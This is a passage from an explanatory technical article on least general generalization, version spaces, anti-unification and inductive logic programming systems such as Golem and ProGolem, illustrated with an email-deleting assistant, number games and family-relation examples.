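# Least General Generalization and Version Spaces for Conservative Concept Learning

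## Learning a concept from a few examples

Concept learning is the task of inferring what else belongs to a group from examples that a teacher has sorted into members and non-members. Two tools from the 1970s suit a cautious learner. A least general generalization is the narrowest description, in a given language, that covers a set of examples. A version space is the set of all descriptions that agree with the examples so far. Both are relevant to software that acts for a person, because it often has only a few examples of what that person wants, and generalizing too far can do damage.

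An *instance* is one thing that may or may not fall under a concept, such as an email. The *concept* is the set of instances that the teacher has in mind. The learner sees only the instances that the teacher has labelled, either as inside the concept (*positive examples*) or as outside it (*negative examples*).

### An assistant that deletes email

Suppose a user teaches an assistant which emails it may delete. The assistant records four attributes of each email: its sender (a newsletter, a shop, a colleague or a bank), whether the user has read it, whether it has an attachment, and whether it is old or new. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 kinds of email. Two emails of the same kind look identical to the assistant, so each kind counts as one instance. The user supplies three labels.

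| Sender | Read? | Attachment? | Age | Delete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newsletter | read | none | old | yes |
| shop | read | none | old | yes |
| colleague | read | attachment | old | no |

This leaves 29 kinds unlabeled. A concept can include or exclude each of them, so 2²⁹ concepts, about 537 million, agree with the user's labels. The labels alone give no reason to prefer one over another.

To go further, the assistant needs a *hypothesis language*, the set of descriptions it can express. A simple one has four slots, each holding either a specific value or the word "any". The description (any, read, any, old) then covers every old email the user has read. There are 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 such descriptions, plus one that covers no emails. The language has no "or", so it cannot express "newsletters or shops".

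A description is *consistent* if it covers every positive example and no negative one. (Any, read, any, old) is inconsistent because it covers the colleague's email, which is a negative example. (Newsletter, read, none, old) is also inconsistent because it doesn't cover the email from the shop, which is a positive example.

One description is *more general than* another if it covers every instance the other covers and at least one more. In this language, each slot of the more general description must contain either "any" or the same value as the other description's slot, and at least one slot must differ. In many pairs, neither description is more general than the other. For example, "everything the user has read" covers 16 kinds of email and "all newsletters" covers 8, but the first is not more general than the second because it doesn't cover unread newsletters.

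Deleting an email the user wanted (a false positive) is worse than leaving clutter in the inbox (a false negative), and in this example a deletion cannot be undone. The assistant can also ask, which takes the user a few seconds. If losing a wanted email is as bad for the user as answering 200 needless questions, deleting without asking makes sense only when the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 200. A rule's agreement with three labels is poor evidence that its error rate is that low.

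### Simple descriptions and conservative ones

A careful learner might not want to settle on the simplest description that fits its examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used a number game to show why in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Someone has a set of whole numbers in mind and answers queries about it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the set, and 4, 14 and 28 are not. Four rules fit these answers.

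| Rule | How many numbers it covers | Numbers it admits without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | infinitely many | −1, 7, 9, 21, 9⁹⁹⁹ and so on |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | none |

All four rules are consistent with the examples, and each is more general than the one below it. The three negative examples don't help choose between them, because all three are even and so only give information about odd and even. Asking whether 9 fits the concept would help, since a "no" would rule out the top two rules and a "yes" would rule out the bottom two.

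"Odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it admits numbers that share nothing with 3 and 19 except being odd. The bare list of examples is the most cautious rule, but it is useless because it can never recognise a fifth member. A *conservative concept* lies between the two. It is a fairly simple description that covers the positive examples and as little else as possible. Arbital describes the odd numbers from 3 to 19 as both simple and conservative, and the primes as slightly more complicated and more conservative still. Which of these a learner should choose remains open, because the definition doesn't specify how much simplicity to give up for a narrower concept. In the email example, the assistant cannot write down a bare list of the two emails it has seen, because the language has no "or".

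This definition also differs slightly from the ordering above. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a conservative boundary as one that "classifies as few things as possible as positive instances", which is a count, while "more general than" compares sets by inclusion. The two measures agree for the four number rules because the rules form a chain. When neither of two descriptions is more general than the other, only a count can rank them.

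Is a conservative concept then anything more than a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives? Readers of Yudkowsky's page raised this, and one of them proposed a formula for the quantity that the learner should minimise:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × complexity

Here λ sets the weight on simplicity, and a false positive is penalized a hundred times as heavily as a false negative. In the number game, this formula selects "odd numbers", the least conservative of the four rules. All four classify the seven labelled numbers perfectly, so both error rates are zero for every rule, and only the complexity term affects the choice, however large the penalty on false positives. The penalty matters only if the false positive rate includes unlabelled numbers, and the learner cannot measure that rate. It must either estimate the rate or treat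 every unlabelled number that a rule admits as a possible mistake, which comes close to the original definition.

According to a reply in the same discussion, this trouble is worthwhile because the examples may be ambiguous in ways the teacher has not noticed, so the simplest rule that fits them may not be the one the teacher meant. Arbital gives the example of a set of photographs in which every camouflaged tank happens to have been photographed on a sunny day and every empty forest on a cloudy one. The simplest rule that separates the two groups concerns the brightness of the pixels. The teacher meant tanks, and would not notice the error until the weather changed.

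### Searching from the narrow end or the broad end

A learner can look for a consistent description from either end of the ordering, and with few examples the choice makes a large difference.

*Specific-to-general* search starts with the first positive example, (newsletter, read, none, old), as the whole description. The shop's email does not fit, so the assistant changes the sender slot to "any", the smallest change that makes it fit. The new description, (any, read, none, old), covers four kinds of email, one for each sender. It already excludes the colleague's email, which has an attachment, so the assistant does not need to change it after the third label.

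*General-to-specific* search begins with (any, any, any, any), which covers all 32 kinds. The two positive examples already fit, but so does the colleague's email, which the assistant has to exclude by filling a slot. Naming a sender would exclude at least one positive example. Requiring unread emails or requiring new emails would exclude both. Requiring no attachment is the only single change that works, and it gives (any, any, none, any), which covers 16 kinds.

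Both results are consistent with all three labels, but they classify 12 kinds of email differently, including a new, unread message from the bank. An assistant that searched from the broad end would delete that message. Its description shrinks only when a negative example forces it to, so the description still covers anything the user forgot to exclude. A search from the narrow end starts with a specific description and expands it only when a positive example requires it. This makes the narrow end the better default for an action that nobody can undo, though it leaves more email in the inbox or requires more questions.

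The narrow result is the least general generalization of the two positive examples. For slots like these, it can be found by comparing values, but descriptions with more structure need a more complex algorithm. The version space contains both results and any consistent descriptions between them. Even the narrow result covers old, read messages from the bank, although the user has never labelled a bank email. The assistant had no way to express "newsletters or shops", so it had to generalize from two senders to all four.

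### Card games and arches

Psychologists described specific-to-general learning in people before anyone programmed it. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin showed people 81 cards that varied in four attributes with three values each. These were the colour, shape and number of the figures, and the number of borders. The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "three green figures", and pointed out one card that satisfied it, called the focus card. The participant then chose more cards one at a time, and the experimenter said whether each one satisfied the rule.

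Of the 4⁴ − 1 = 255 rules that fix one or more attributes, only 15 fit any given focus card. *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks* (Lyle, 1974) describes how people might proceed from there. In *conservative focusing*, the participant changes one attribute of the focus card at a time. If the focus card has three green squares and one border, a "no" for three red squares and one border shows that colour matters, and a "yes" for three green circles and one border shows that shape does not. At most four more cards settle all four attributes. No other strategy can guarantee to use fewer, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight of the 15 rules.

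*Focus gambling* means changing two or more attributes at once. A "yes" shows with one card that several attributes are irrelevant, but a "no" leaves the participant unsure which change caused it. Lyle thought that gamblers would probably need fewer cards on average. That can be true only if rules with few attributes are more common than the others. When all 15 rules are equally likely, the best possible average is 59/15, or about 3.9 cards, and conservative focusing already achieves it.

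"Conservative" has a narrower sense in this work than in Yudkowsky's. It describes a player who makes sure of learning something definite from each card, in a game where a wrong "yes" was no worse than a wrong "no". The direction of search is the same, though, because the player starts from the complete description of one positive example and drops whatever turns out not to matter.

Two other strategies in Lyle's account resemble tools that computer scientists later built. In the first, a participant could hold all 15 rules in mind and eliminate those that each answer contradicts, which is in effect a version space. Bruner and his colleagues found nobody who managed this. In the second, a participant could collect cards that satisfy the rule and look for what they have in common, which is a least general generalization done by eye. Bruner's group had apparently not explored this strategy,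 but 16 of 29 people in Lyle's pilot study used it.

Patrick Winston brought this kind of learning to computers in his 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. His program learned what an arch is from descriptions of toy blocks, in which a network of relations recorded which blocks support or touch each other. Winston explained the steps in *Lecture 15* of a 2010 MIT course. The description of the first arch is the starting model. The teacher then presents a *near miss*, which is not an arch but differs from the model in only one respect. If the near miss lacks the support relations, "supports" in the model becomes "must support". If its two uprights touch, the model gains "must not touch". Further positive examples loosen the model. For example, if the first arch has a white top and a later one has a red top, the model allows "red or white".

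When Winston's program was shown an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, it could generalize the top piece to "brick or wedge", block, toy, or any physical object. It chose "brick or wedge", the most specific category, which Winston calls "a conservative generalization". The program therefore worked from specific to general on positive examples, while near misses made the model more restrictive.

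The method depends heavily on the teacher, because the learner can infer more from the same three labels in one order than in another. In the email example, the colleague's email differs from the newsletter in both sender and attachment. If it came second, a learner of this type could not tell which difference ruled it out. When it comes third, the shop's email has already changed the sender slot to "any", so the colleague's email differs from the current description only in the attachment, and the learner can infer that the attachment matters.

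Ryszard Michalski's program at the University of Illinois, which Winston covers in the same lecture, did not need a careful teacher. It took in all the examples at once, picked one positive example as a seed, and adjusted its description until it covered the positive examples and none of the negative ones. There were too many possible adjustments to explore them all, so at each step the program kept only a few of the most promising descriptions. Michalski used it to write descriptions of soybean diseases.

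## Computing the least general generalization of terms and clauses

The email assistant could find its narrowest description by comparing four slots, but many examples don't fit into a fixed row of slots. An email can be a reply to a reply, and in Winston's arches some blocks rest on others. In 1970 Gordon Plotkin, then a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, and John Reynolds, an American computer scientist, independently published an algorithm that generalizes nested descriptions. According to Østvold's *A functional reconstruction of anti-unification* (2004), their versions were similar, and both men proved them correct. Computer scientists now call the procedure *anti-unification*.

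### Terms and substitutions

A *term* names a thing. It can be a constant such as a or b, which stands for one particular thing; a variable such as x or y, which can stand for anything; or a function symbol applied to other terms. If a is Ana and g means "the manager of", then g(a) is Ana's manager and g(g(a)) is her manager's manager. A *predicate* applied to terms makes a statement. If P(u, v) means "u emailed v", then P(g(a), a) means that Ana's manager emailed Ana.

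A *substitution* replaces variables with terms, using the same term for every occurrence of a variable. For example, replacing x with a turns P(g(x), x) into P(g(a), a). One expression is at least as general as another if some substitution turns the first into the second. P(g(x), x) is therefore more general than P(g(a), a), and it covers every case of someone's manager emailing them.

### The 1970 algorithm

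The algorithm compares two expressions from the outside in and keeps a table of the differences it has met. Gérard Huet wrote it in a compact recursive form in 1976:

1. If the two outer symbols are the same, keep the symbol and compare the arguments one by one.
2. If the outer symbols differ, look up the pair of terms in the table. If the pair is new, give it a new variable and record it.
3. If the pair is already in the table, use its existing variable again.

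*Anti-Unification Completeness Analysis in PVS* (Ayala-Rincón, Dias Lima et al., 2026) traces the algorithm on f(g(c, d), c) and f(g(g(u, v), v), g(u, v)).

| Part of the first term | Part of the second term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| f(…) | f(…) | keep f |
| g(c, d) | g(g(u, v), v) | keep g |
| c | g(u, v) | new variable x |
| d | v | new variable y |
| c | g(u, v) | x again |

The result is f(g(x, y), x). Replacing x with c and y with d gives back the first term, and replacing x with g(u, v) and y with v gives back the second.

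Without the third rule, the result is not least. For example, P(g(a), a) and P(g(b), b) could mean that Ana's manager emailed Ana and Ben's manager emailed Ben. The pair (a, b) occurs twice, and the algorithm replaces it with x both times, which gives P(g(x), x). If it used a new variable for the second occurrence, it would return P(g(x), y), meaning that anyone's manager emailed anyone. This also covers both examples, but it is more general, because replacing y with x gives P(g(x), x). In a firm of 100 people, P(g(x), x) covers 100 statements of this form and P(g(x), y) covers 10,000.

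With more than two examples, the learner generalizes the first two, then generalizes the result with the third, and so on. The order does not affect the final result. If the third example is that Carla's manager emailed Dan, P(g(c), d), the algorithm compares x with c and then x with d. These are different pairs, so they get different variables, and the generalization no longer requires the sender to be the recipient's manager.

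The same rule explains why the result is least. Suppose another expression h also covers both examples, so that one substitution turns h into the first example and another turns it into the second. Each variable in h then corresponds to a pair of terms, one from each example. Replacing each variable with the generalization of its pair, using the same table, turns h into the algorithm's result, so h is at least as general as that result. A variable that occurs twice in h corresponds to the same pair both times, and the argument works only if the algorithm generalizes that pair the same way each time. The result is also unique up to renaming variables, because any two least expressions would each be at least as general as the other.

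Ayala-Rincón and colleagues proved this property in PVS, a program that checks proofs. An earlier PVS proof had shown that the algorithm always stops and that its output covers both inputs. Almost 30% of the proof commands for coverage dealt with the third rule, which only reuses a variable. Comparing anti-unification with *unification*, the operation it is named after, helps to explain the effort. Unification looks for a substitution that makes two expressions identical, and it fails when it meets two different function symbols. Anti-unification never fails on two terms, but it has to record each difference and recognise it if it recurs.

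The algorithm is also fast, with a running time proportional to the size of the terms, and it is still used. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) uses a version that starts with a single variable, which covers everything, and repeatedly applies two rules. The first moves a symbol that both examples share into the description, and the second merges variables that stand for the same pair of terms. The algorithm stops only when it can't make the description any more specific, so it ends at the narrowest description, unlike the broad search in the email example.

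### From terms to rules

A learner often needs to generalize rules as well as single statements. A *literal* is a statement or its negation, and a *clause* is a set of literals of which at least one must hold, whatever values its variables take. The rule "if A and B, then C" is the clause {¬A, ¬B, C}, because the rule holds whenever A is false, B is false or C is true. Logic programmers write it as C ← A, B.

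Clause C *subsumes* clause D if some substitution for C's variables turns C into a subset of D. "Delete every newsletter" subsumes "delete every newsletter that the user has read", because the second rule has the same literals plus one more condition. The rule with fewer conditions applies to more emails, so the subsuming clause is the more general one. Plotkin wrote this as C ≤ D, with the more general clause on the smaller side, while Reynolds wrote the order the other way round, as Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf note in *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses*.

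The algorithm for finding the LGG of two clauses pairs each literal in the first with every compatible literal in the second, meaning one with the same predicate and sign (positive or negated). It then generalizes each pair with the term algorithm, using one table of variables for the whole clause, and removes redundant literals from the result.

Plotkin's 1970 paper has an example about heated iron. One bit of iron melted when someone heated it to 419°C, and so did another:

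- Melted(bit1) ← Iron(bit1), Heated(bit1, 419)
- Melted(bit2) ← Iron(bit2), Heated(bit2, 419)

The clauses have three compatible pairs of literals, and the variable x replaces bit1 and bit2 in each. The LGG is Melted(x) ← Iron(x), Heated(x, 419), so any bit of iron heated to 419°C melts. This rule is false, as were both examples, because iron melts at about 1,538°C. Using a different variable for each pair would give Melted(x) ← Iron(y), Heated(z, 419). Under that rule, everything melts if any object is iron and any object, even a different one, is heated to 419°C.

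The conditions in the iron clauses can be paired in only one way, but Plotkin's board game allows more pairings. In one version, the board has two squares, each holding an X or an O, and the learner sees two winning positions. The first has X on both squares. The second has X on square 1 and O on square 2. Each condition in the first position pairs with both conditions in the second.

| First position | Second position | Generalization |
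|---|---|---|
| square 1 has X | square 1 has X | square 1 has X |
| square 1 has X | square 2 has O | square s has m |
| square 2 has X | square 1 has X | square t has X |
| square 2 has X | square 2 has O | square 2 has m |

The variable m appears twice because the pair (X, O) does. The second and third of the four conditions are redundant, since replacing s with 2 turns the second into the fourth, and replacing t with 1 turns the third into the first. Under the remaining two conditions, a position wins if square 1 has X and square 2 has any mark.

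Pairing different squares can add information, even though both of the conditions it produced earlier disappeared. Suppose the winning positions are X on square 1 with O on square 2, and O on square 1 with X on square 2. Comparing each square only with itself gives "square 1 has some mark and square 2 has some mark", which covers all four possible boards. The other two pairs add "some square has X" and "some square has O". Neither is redundant, and the full rule covers only the two positions the learner has seen.

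Plotkin proved that every finite set of clauses has an LGG under subsumption. The argument for terms also works for clauses. If another clause subsumes both examples, each of its literals corresponds to a compatible pair, and the generalization of that pair is in the LGG. The same substitution as before therefore turns the other clause into a subset of the LGG. Uniqueness is slightly weaker than for terms, because two clauses can subsume each other without having the same number of literals. Removing redundant literals leaves a clause that is unique apart from the names of its variables.

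### How quickly the clauses grow

If two clauses each have nine conditions with the same predicate, as two positions in noughts and crosses would, the algorithm makes 9 × 9 = 81 pairs. The LGG of five such clauses can have 9⁵ = 59,049 literals. Cerna and Kutsia (2023) note in their survey, *Anti-unification and Generalization*, that the LGG's size can in general grow exponentially with the number of clauses.

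Removing redundant literals can greatly shrink a generalization. For two positions on a nine-square board whose squares hold X, O or a blank, comparing each square with the same square in the other position produces nine conditions that must stay. Of the other 72, at most three can survive: that some square has X, that some square has O and that some square is blank. The reduced rule therefore has at most 12 conditions. Reducing before adding a third position leaves at most 12 × 9 = 108 pairs to generalize, compared with 729 without reduction.

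Reduction can itself be slow. To check whether a literal is redundant, the learner must test whether the whole clause subsumes the clause without that literal. Each literal may match several others, and the choices have to agree wherever literals share a variable. Deciding subsumption is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The test is easy in the board game because each condition has its own square. It can be much harder for clauses that describe networks of relations, such as who emailed whom. Adding background facts to every example, as a relative LGG does, makes the clauses longer.

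### When subsumption misses a better rule

Subsumption compares the wording of two clauses, so it can miss what a rule implies when someone applies it more than once. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf give an example with a *recursive* rule, one whose conclusion can serve as its own condition. Read P as "may be deleted" and f as "the reply to":

- P(f(f(a))) ← P(a): if email a may be deleted, so may the reply to the reply to a.
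- P(f(b)) ← P(b): if email b may be deleted, so may the reply to b.

A sensible generalization is P(f(x)) ← P(x), which says that any reply to a deletable email may be deleted. It implies the second example directly and the first in two steps. But it doesn't subsume the first, because no single substitution produces f(f(a)) in the conclusion and a in the condition. The LGG under subsumption is P(f(y)) ← P(x), which is more general than P(f(x)) ← P(x). Under this rule, if any email may be deleted, so may every reply to any email, so an assistant that followed it would delete far more than either example suggests.

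The same problem can arise for rules without function symbols. P(x, y, z) ← P(y, z, x) and P(x, y, z) ← P(z, x, y) are logically equivalent, because applying either one repeatedly gives every rotation of the three items. Yet their LGG under subsumption is P(x, y, z) ← P(u, v, w), which means that if P holds for some three items, it holds for every three items.

The obvious repair is to call one clause more general than another when it logically implies it. This fixes both examples but creates new problems. No algorithm can decide implication between clauses in every case, even for *Horn clauses*, which have at most one conclusion. A least generalization may also not exist. Suppose one rule allows the deletion of the reply to the reply to any deletable email, and another allows the deletion of the next reply after that. Two Horn clauses generalize them, and neither implies the other:

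- P(f(x)) ← P(x): the reply to a deletable email may be deleted.
- P(f(f(y))) ← P(x): if any email may be deleted, so may every reply to a reply.

Both are *minimal*: no strictly less general Horn clause covers the examples. Subsumption would have given only the second, which is much more dangerous for an email assistant. A language that allows "or" in the conclusion has a single least generalization of the pair, but that rule is weaker and less useful: if x may be deleted, then for any y, either the reply to x or the reply to the reply to y may be deleted.

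Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf proved that if a finite set of clauses includes at least one that has no function symbols and isn't trivially true, a least generalization under implication exists and can be computed. The language must allow clauses with several conclusions. The result applies to many practical systems, since more than half of the rule-learning systems in a 1992 survey used only clauses without function symbols. A least generalization is not guaranteed to exist when implication may use background knowledge, but *An algorithm for inducing least generalization under relative implication* (Boytcheva and Markov, 2002) describes restrictions that restore the guarantee.

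### Several minimal generalizations

Uniqueness can also fail when different expressions mean the same thing. For example, the order in which we list the items in a shopping basket does not matter. Suppose one basket holds two apples and a banana, and another holds two bananas and an apple. One minimal generalization is "two of one item and one of another", and another is "an apple, a banana and one more item". Neither is more general than the other, so a learner that returns only one makes a choice that the examples do not support.

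Cerna and Kutsia classify languages by how many minimal generalizations a pair of expressions can have.

| What counts as equal | Minimal generalizations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| only identical terms | always one | P(g(a), a) and P(g(b), b) |
| the same items in any order or grouping | finitely many, sometimes several | the two baskets |
| h(x, x) and x | sometimes infinitely many | h(a, b) and h(b, a) |
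| x + 0 and x, and also x × 1 and x | sometimes none | 0 and 1 |

In the last row, "none" means that no set of minimal generalizations accounts for all the other generalizations. Forbidding repeated variables guarantees a finite set again, but it rules out descriptions such as P(g(x), x), which were the reason for tracking repeated differences.

Restricting variables to categories can also leave expressions without a unique least general generalization. *Generalization with Taxonomic Information* (Frisch and Page) gives an example in which Clyde and Jumbo both eat peanuts, and both are elephants and circus animals. If each variable can carry only one category, there are two minimal generalizations: every elephant eats peanuts, and every circus animal eats peanuts. Ordinary anti-unification ignores the categories and produces the generalization that everything eats peanuts. Keeping all the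 minimal generalizations is safer, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the expression. In a version space, the specific boundary would then have several members.

Clauses avoid this problem because a rule can require x to be both an elephant and a circus animal. If two clauses both generalize the examples, a learner can rename their variables and put all their literals into one clause, which is no more general than either. So clauses have a unique LGG even though the order of their literals doesn't matter, but combining literals makes the clauses larger.

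Yernaux and Vanhoof (2019), in *Anti-unification in Constraint Logic Programming*, work with programs that contain constraints such as X > 2 and X < 10. Plotkin's order counts A > 2 and B < 10 as a generalization of that pair, although this loses the requirement that a single number lie between 2 and 10. Yernaux and Vanhoof therefore don't let two variables in a generalization stand for the same variable in an example. The result can never have more literals than either input, but it may no longer be unique. For {f(X), g(Y), h(X, Y)} and {f(R), g(U), h(T, S)}, both {f(X), g(Y)} and {h(X, Y)} are minimal generalizations. Finding the one with the most literals is NP-hard, so they also provide a faster approximation algorithm.

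### Descriptions that can always be narrower

In *description logics*, a learner can sometimes keep narrowing a description forever. These languages are the basis of OWL 2, a standard for writing ontologies, which are formal accounts of the categories in a field and how they relate. *Least General Generalizations in Description Logic* (Jung, Lutz and Wolter, 2020) gives an example that fits a web page with a link to itself. The page links to something. It also links to something that links to something, and so on without end. Each description is narrower than the last, but every description must be finite, so none is the narrowest.

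Adding a statement to the ontology or a second example can restore a narrowest description. Suppose the page is an archive page, and the ontology states that every archive page links to an archive page. "Archive page" then implies the whole chain and is the narrowest description. Now suppose the ontology lacks that statement, and a second archive page has no links but cites itself. Neither page has a narrowest description on its own, but the two together do. It is "archive page", because they have nothing else in common. A learner that tried to find each page's narrowest description before combining the results would not find this shared description.

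*Most Specific Generalizations w.r.t. General EL-TBoxes* (Zarrieß and Turhan, 2013) gives the exact conditions under which a least generalization exists in EL, a simple description logic, given an ontology. Jung and colleagues then showed that an algorithm can always decide whether one exists in this setting, although it may take exponential time. They also showed that no algorithm can decide this in every case if the language can follow relations backwards, such as from a page to the pages that link to it. A learner can still approximate a least generalization, for example by limiting how many links a description may follow.

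Computer programs raise a related difficulty because they contain local names, such as function parameters, that a programmer can rename without changing what the program does. Anyone generalizing code edits has to handle these names. In general, expressions with such names have no least generalization, but Baumgartner, Kutsia and colleagues (2025), in *Nominal Anti-Unification*, show that a unique one exists if generalizations may use only a finite set of names. *Generalization Problems with Atom-Variables in Languages with Binders and Equational Theories* (2025) extends this work to operations where order or grouping doesn't matter, but leaves neutral elements, such as 0 in addition, for future work.

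In *Algebraic Anti-Unification*, Antić (2024) proposes comparing descriptions by the values they can take, regardless of the symbols they contain. The 1970 algorithm treats 12 and 18 as two different constants, so it returns a variable that covers every number. A learner that can use multiplication could return 6 × x, which covers only multiples of six. For plain terms, Antić's ordering agrees with Plotkin's, and there is always one least generalization. For other kinds of values there may be several or none, and Antić leaves open the general problem of determining which case applies.

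## Using background knowledge in inductive logic programming

The LGG of two clauses can keep only what the clauses contain, and examples often contain very little. Suppose a learner has to work out what "daughter" means from daughter(mary, ann) and daughter(eve, tom), where daughter(X, Y) means that X is a daughter of Y. These statements have only the predicate in common, so their LGG is daughter(X, Y). No narrower description covers both examples, but this one is useless because it makes everyone a daughter of everyone.

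The learner needs to know more about these people, such as who is whose parent. *Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is the study of learning logical rules from examples and background knowledge of this kind. An early source is Plotkin's doctoral thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference* (1971), which defined generalization relative to a body of knowledge. Plotkin also wrote a program that found definitions in noughts and crosses and in family relationships.

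### The daughter example

Institut AIFB's *Induktives logisches Programmieren* (2002), a set of German lecture slides, gives the learner seven facts about five people:

- Ann is a parent of Mary and of Tom.
- Tom is a parent of Eve and of Ian.
- Ann, Mary and Eve are female.

Clause C subsumes clause D *relative to* background knowledge B if, for some substitution θ, B and Cθ together imply D. The *relative LGG* is the least general clause that covers all the examples under this ordering. Riguzzi, in *Inductive Logic Programming*, gives a simple recipe for backgrounds that consist only of facts without variables. The learner attaches every fact to each example as a condition, then computes an ordinary LGG:

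relative LGG of e₁ and e₂ = LGG of (e₁ ← B) and (e₂ ← B)

The first example becomes "Mary is a daughter of Ann if Ann is a parent of Mary, Ann is a parent of Tom", and so on through all seven facts. Because the facts are true, adding them as conditions doesn't weaken the example, and it gives the algorithm conditions to compare. Pairing each of the four parent facts with all four in the other clause gives 16 conditions, and pairing the three female facts the same way gives nine more. In the result, X stands for the pair (mary, eve) and Y for (ann, tom).

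| What the algorithm pairs | Example of the resulting condition | Number |
|---|---|---|
| a fact with itself | parent(ann, mary) | 7 |
| the facts about Mary and Ann with those about Eve and Tom | parent(Y, X) and female(X) | 2 |
| any other two facts | parent(Y, Z), where Z stands for (mary, ian) | 16 |

The 16 conditions in the last row are redundant. For example, parent(Y, Z) requires Y to have some child, which parent(Y, X) already guarantees. One substitution turns all 16 into conditions from the other two rows, so the clause without them is equivalent to the original under ordinary subsumption. This equivalence doesn't depend on the background facts being correct.

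Removing the seven facts is safe only because the background contains them. If Ann is Mary's parent, a rule with the extra condition "Ann is a parent of Mary" applies to the same cases as a rule without it. Riguzzi therefore distinguishes plain equivalence from equivalence relative to the background. If someone later corrected that fact, only the shorter rule would still apply.

Two conditions remain:

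daughter(X, Y) ← female(X), parent(Y, X)

X is a daughter of Y if X is female and Y is a parent of X. Removing either condition makes the rule more general, even relative to the background. The table shows how many of the 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs each version covers.

| Conditions | Pairs covered | A mistake it makes |
|---|---|---|
| X is female and Y is a parent of X | 2 | none |
| Y is a parent of X | 4 | Tom is a daughter of Ann |
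| X is female | 15 | Eve is a daughter of Ann |
| none | 25 | both of these |

The two-condition rule covers only the two pairs that the teacher supplied, so it identifies no new pairs among these five people. It becomes useful when applied to a new family.

### Removing conditions that only seem irrelevant

Practical systems often use a looser test for removing conditions. Horváth, in *Inductive Logic Programming*, calls a condition irrelevant if the clause without it covers at least as many positive examples and no more negative ones. This test produces the same daughter rule in Horváth's example because the teacher also supplies two negative examples, daughter(tom, ann) and daughter(eve, ann). Removing female(X) would admit Tom as Ann's daughter, and removing parent(Y, X) would admit Eve.

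The result depends entirely on those negatives. If the teacher had not mentioned Tom, female(X) would count as irrelevant and the rule would classify every son as a daughter. Without any negatives, every condition is irrelevant and the learner returns to daughter(X, Y). A conservative learner can safely remove conditions that the background makes redundant. Removing conditions because they aren't needed to exclude a negative example is a different operation, although both shorten the rule and are often called simplification.

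### Golem

The procedure for computing the relative LGG can fail when the background knowledge contains rules. If one rule says that the reply to any email is also an email, a single email implies infinitely many facts, and the learner can never finish attaching them. Muggleton and De Raedt's (1994) survey of the field, *Inductive Logic Programming*, reports that Plotkin showed the relative LGG of two clauses need not be finite.

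Finite backgrounds can also produce very large relative LGGs. The relative LGG of two examples in the family had 25 conditions before reduction. Three examples would give 4³ + 3³ = 91, and ten would give more than 1.1 million.

*Efficient Induction of Logic Programs* (Muggleton and Feng, 1990) introduced Golem, a system that deals with both problems. Golem replaces the background rules with the facts it can derive from them in a limited number of steps. It also accepts only *determinate* conditions. A condition is determinate if each of its new variables can take at most one value once the earlier parts of the rule have fixed the others. "Z is the birth mother of X" is determinate because X has only one birth mother, but "Z is a child of Y" is not, because Ann has two children. The number i limits how far a chain of such conditions can lead from the rule's conclusion, and j limits how many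 terms each link can depend on. For fixed i and j, the length of the relative LGG has a polynomial bound, however many examples it covers.

Riguzzi sets out the procedure:

1. Pick several pairs of positive examples at random and compute the relative LGG of each pair. Keep the one that covers the most positive examples and no negative ones.
2. Pick more positive examples at random and generalize the current rule with each of them. Again keep the best result that covers no negative example, and continue while there are improvements.
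3. Remove conditions from the rule for as long as it still covers no negative example.
4. Set aside the positive examples that the rule covers, and start again with the rest until none remain.

Sampling helps because the concept may need several rules. Two examples that belong under different rules tend to have a broad LGG that covers a negative example, so Golem discards it and uses a better pair. The last step lets Golem express the "or" that the email assistant's language could not, since a set of rules covers every example that at least one of its rules covers.

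The third step matters most for a cautious learner. From the email assistant's narrow rule, (any, read, none, old), Golem's pruning would remove "read" and then "old", because "no attachment" is enough to exclude the colleague's email. Golem would therefore start from the narrow end but finish with the same rule that the search from the broad end found. An assistant that deletes email would do better to skip this step and remove only the conditions that the background knowledge makes redundant.

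Muggleton and De Raedt say that Golem could learn quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, from as few as six or ten examples. It needed a good deal of background knowledge to do so, including definitions of how to split a list around a value and how to join two lists.

Golem also had some success in biology. In 1992 Muggleton, Ross King and Michael Sternberg used it to predict which parts of a protein coil into helices. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and each residue has only one neighbour at a given distance along the chain in a given direction, so the determinacy restriction does little harm. The training data were 12 proteins with 1,612 residues, and the background knowledge described the residues' chemical and physical properties. On four other proteins with 416 residues, Golem's rules were right for 81% of residues, compared with 73% for an earlier learning program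 on the same data. This was a good result for its time, but it covers only one class of proteins, and a test set of four is small. The 19% error rate is also far above the 1 in 200 that the email assistant needed.

### ProGolem and shorter generalizations

Determinacy excludes many ordinary relations. A train can have several cars and an atom can have several bonds, so Golem could not learn from descriptions of molecules by their atoms and bonds. In *Towards a system based on asymmetric relative minimal generalisation* (2009), Muggleton, Santos and Tamaddoni-Nezhad proposed a way to keep rules short without this restriction. Their method became the basis of ProGolem.

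Their method starts from a *bottom clause*, the most specific rule the language allows for one chosen example. The learner then checks the conditions in order against a second example and deletes the first one that prevents the rule from covering it. It also deletes any condition that has lost its connection to the rule's conclusion. It repeats these steps until the rule covers the second example. Because the method only deletes conditions, the result cannot be longer than the bottom clause, however many more examples the learner adds.

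The price is that the result is no longer unique, and it can be broader than the relative LGG. Muggleton and colleagues prove this with an abstract example that also works for a group of people. Ana belongs to the group, and has both emailed and phoned herself. Ben belongs to it too. He has emailed himself and Carla, and Carla has phoned Dan. Two different rules are minimal in the sense that the method uses:

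- X belongs to the group if X has emailed X.
- X belongs to the group if X has emailed someone who has phoned someone.

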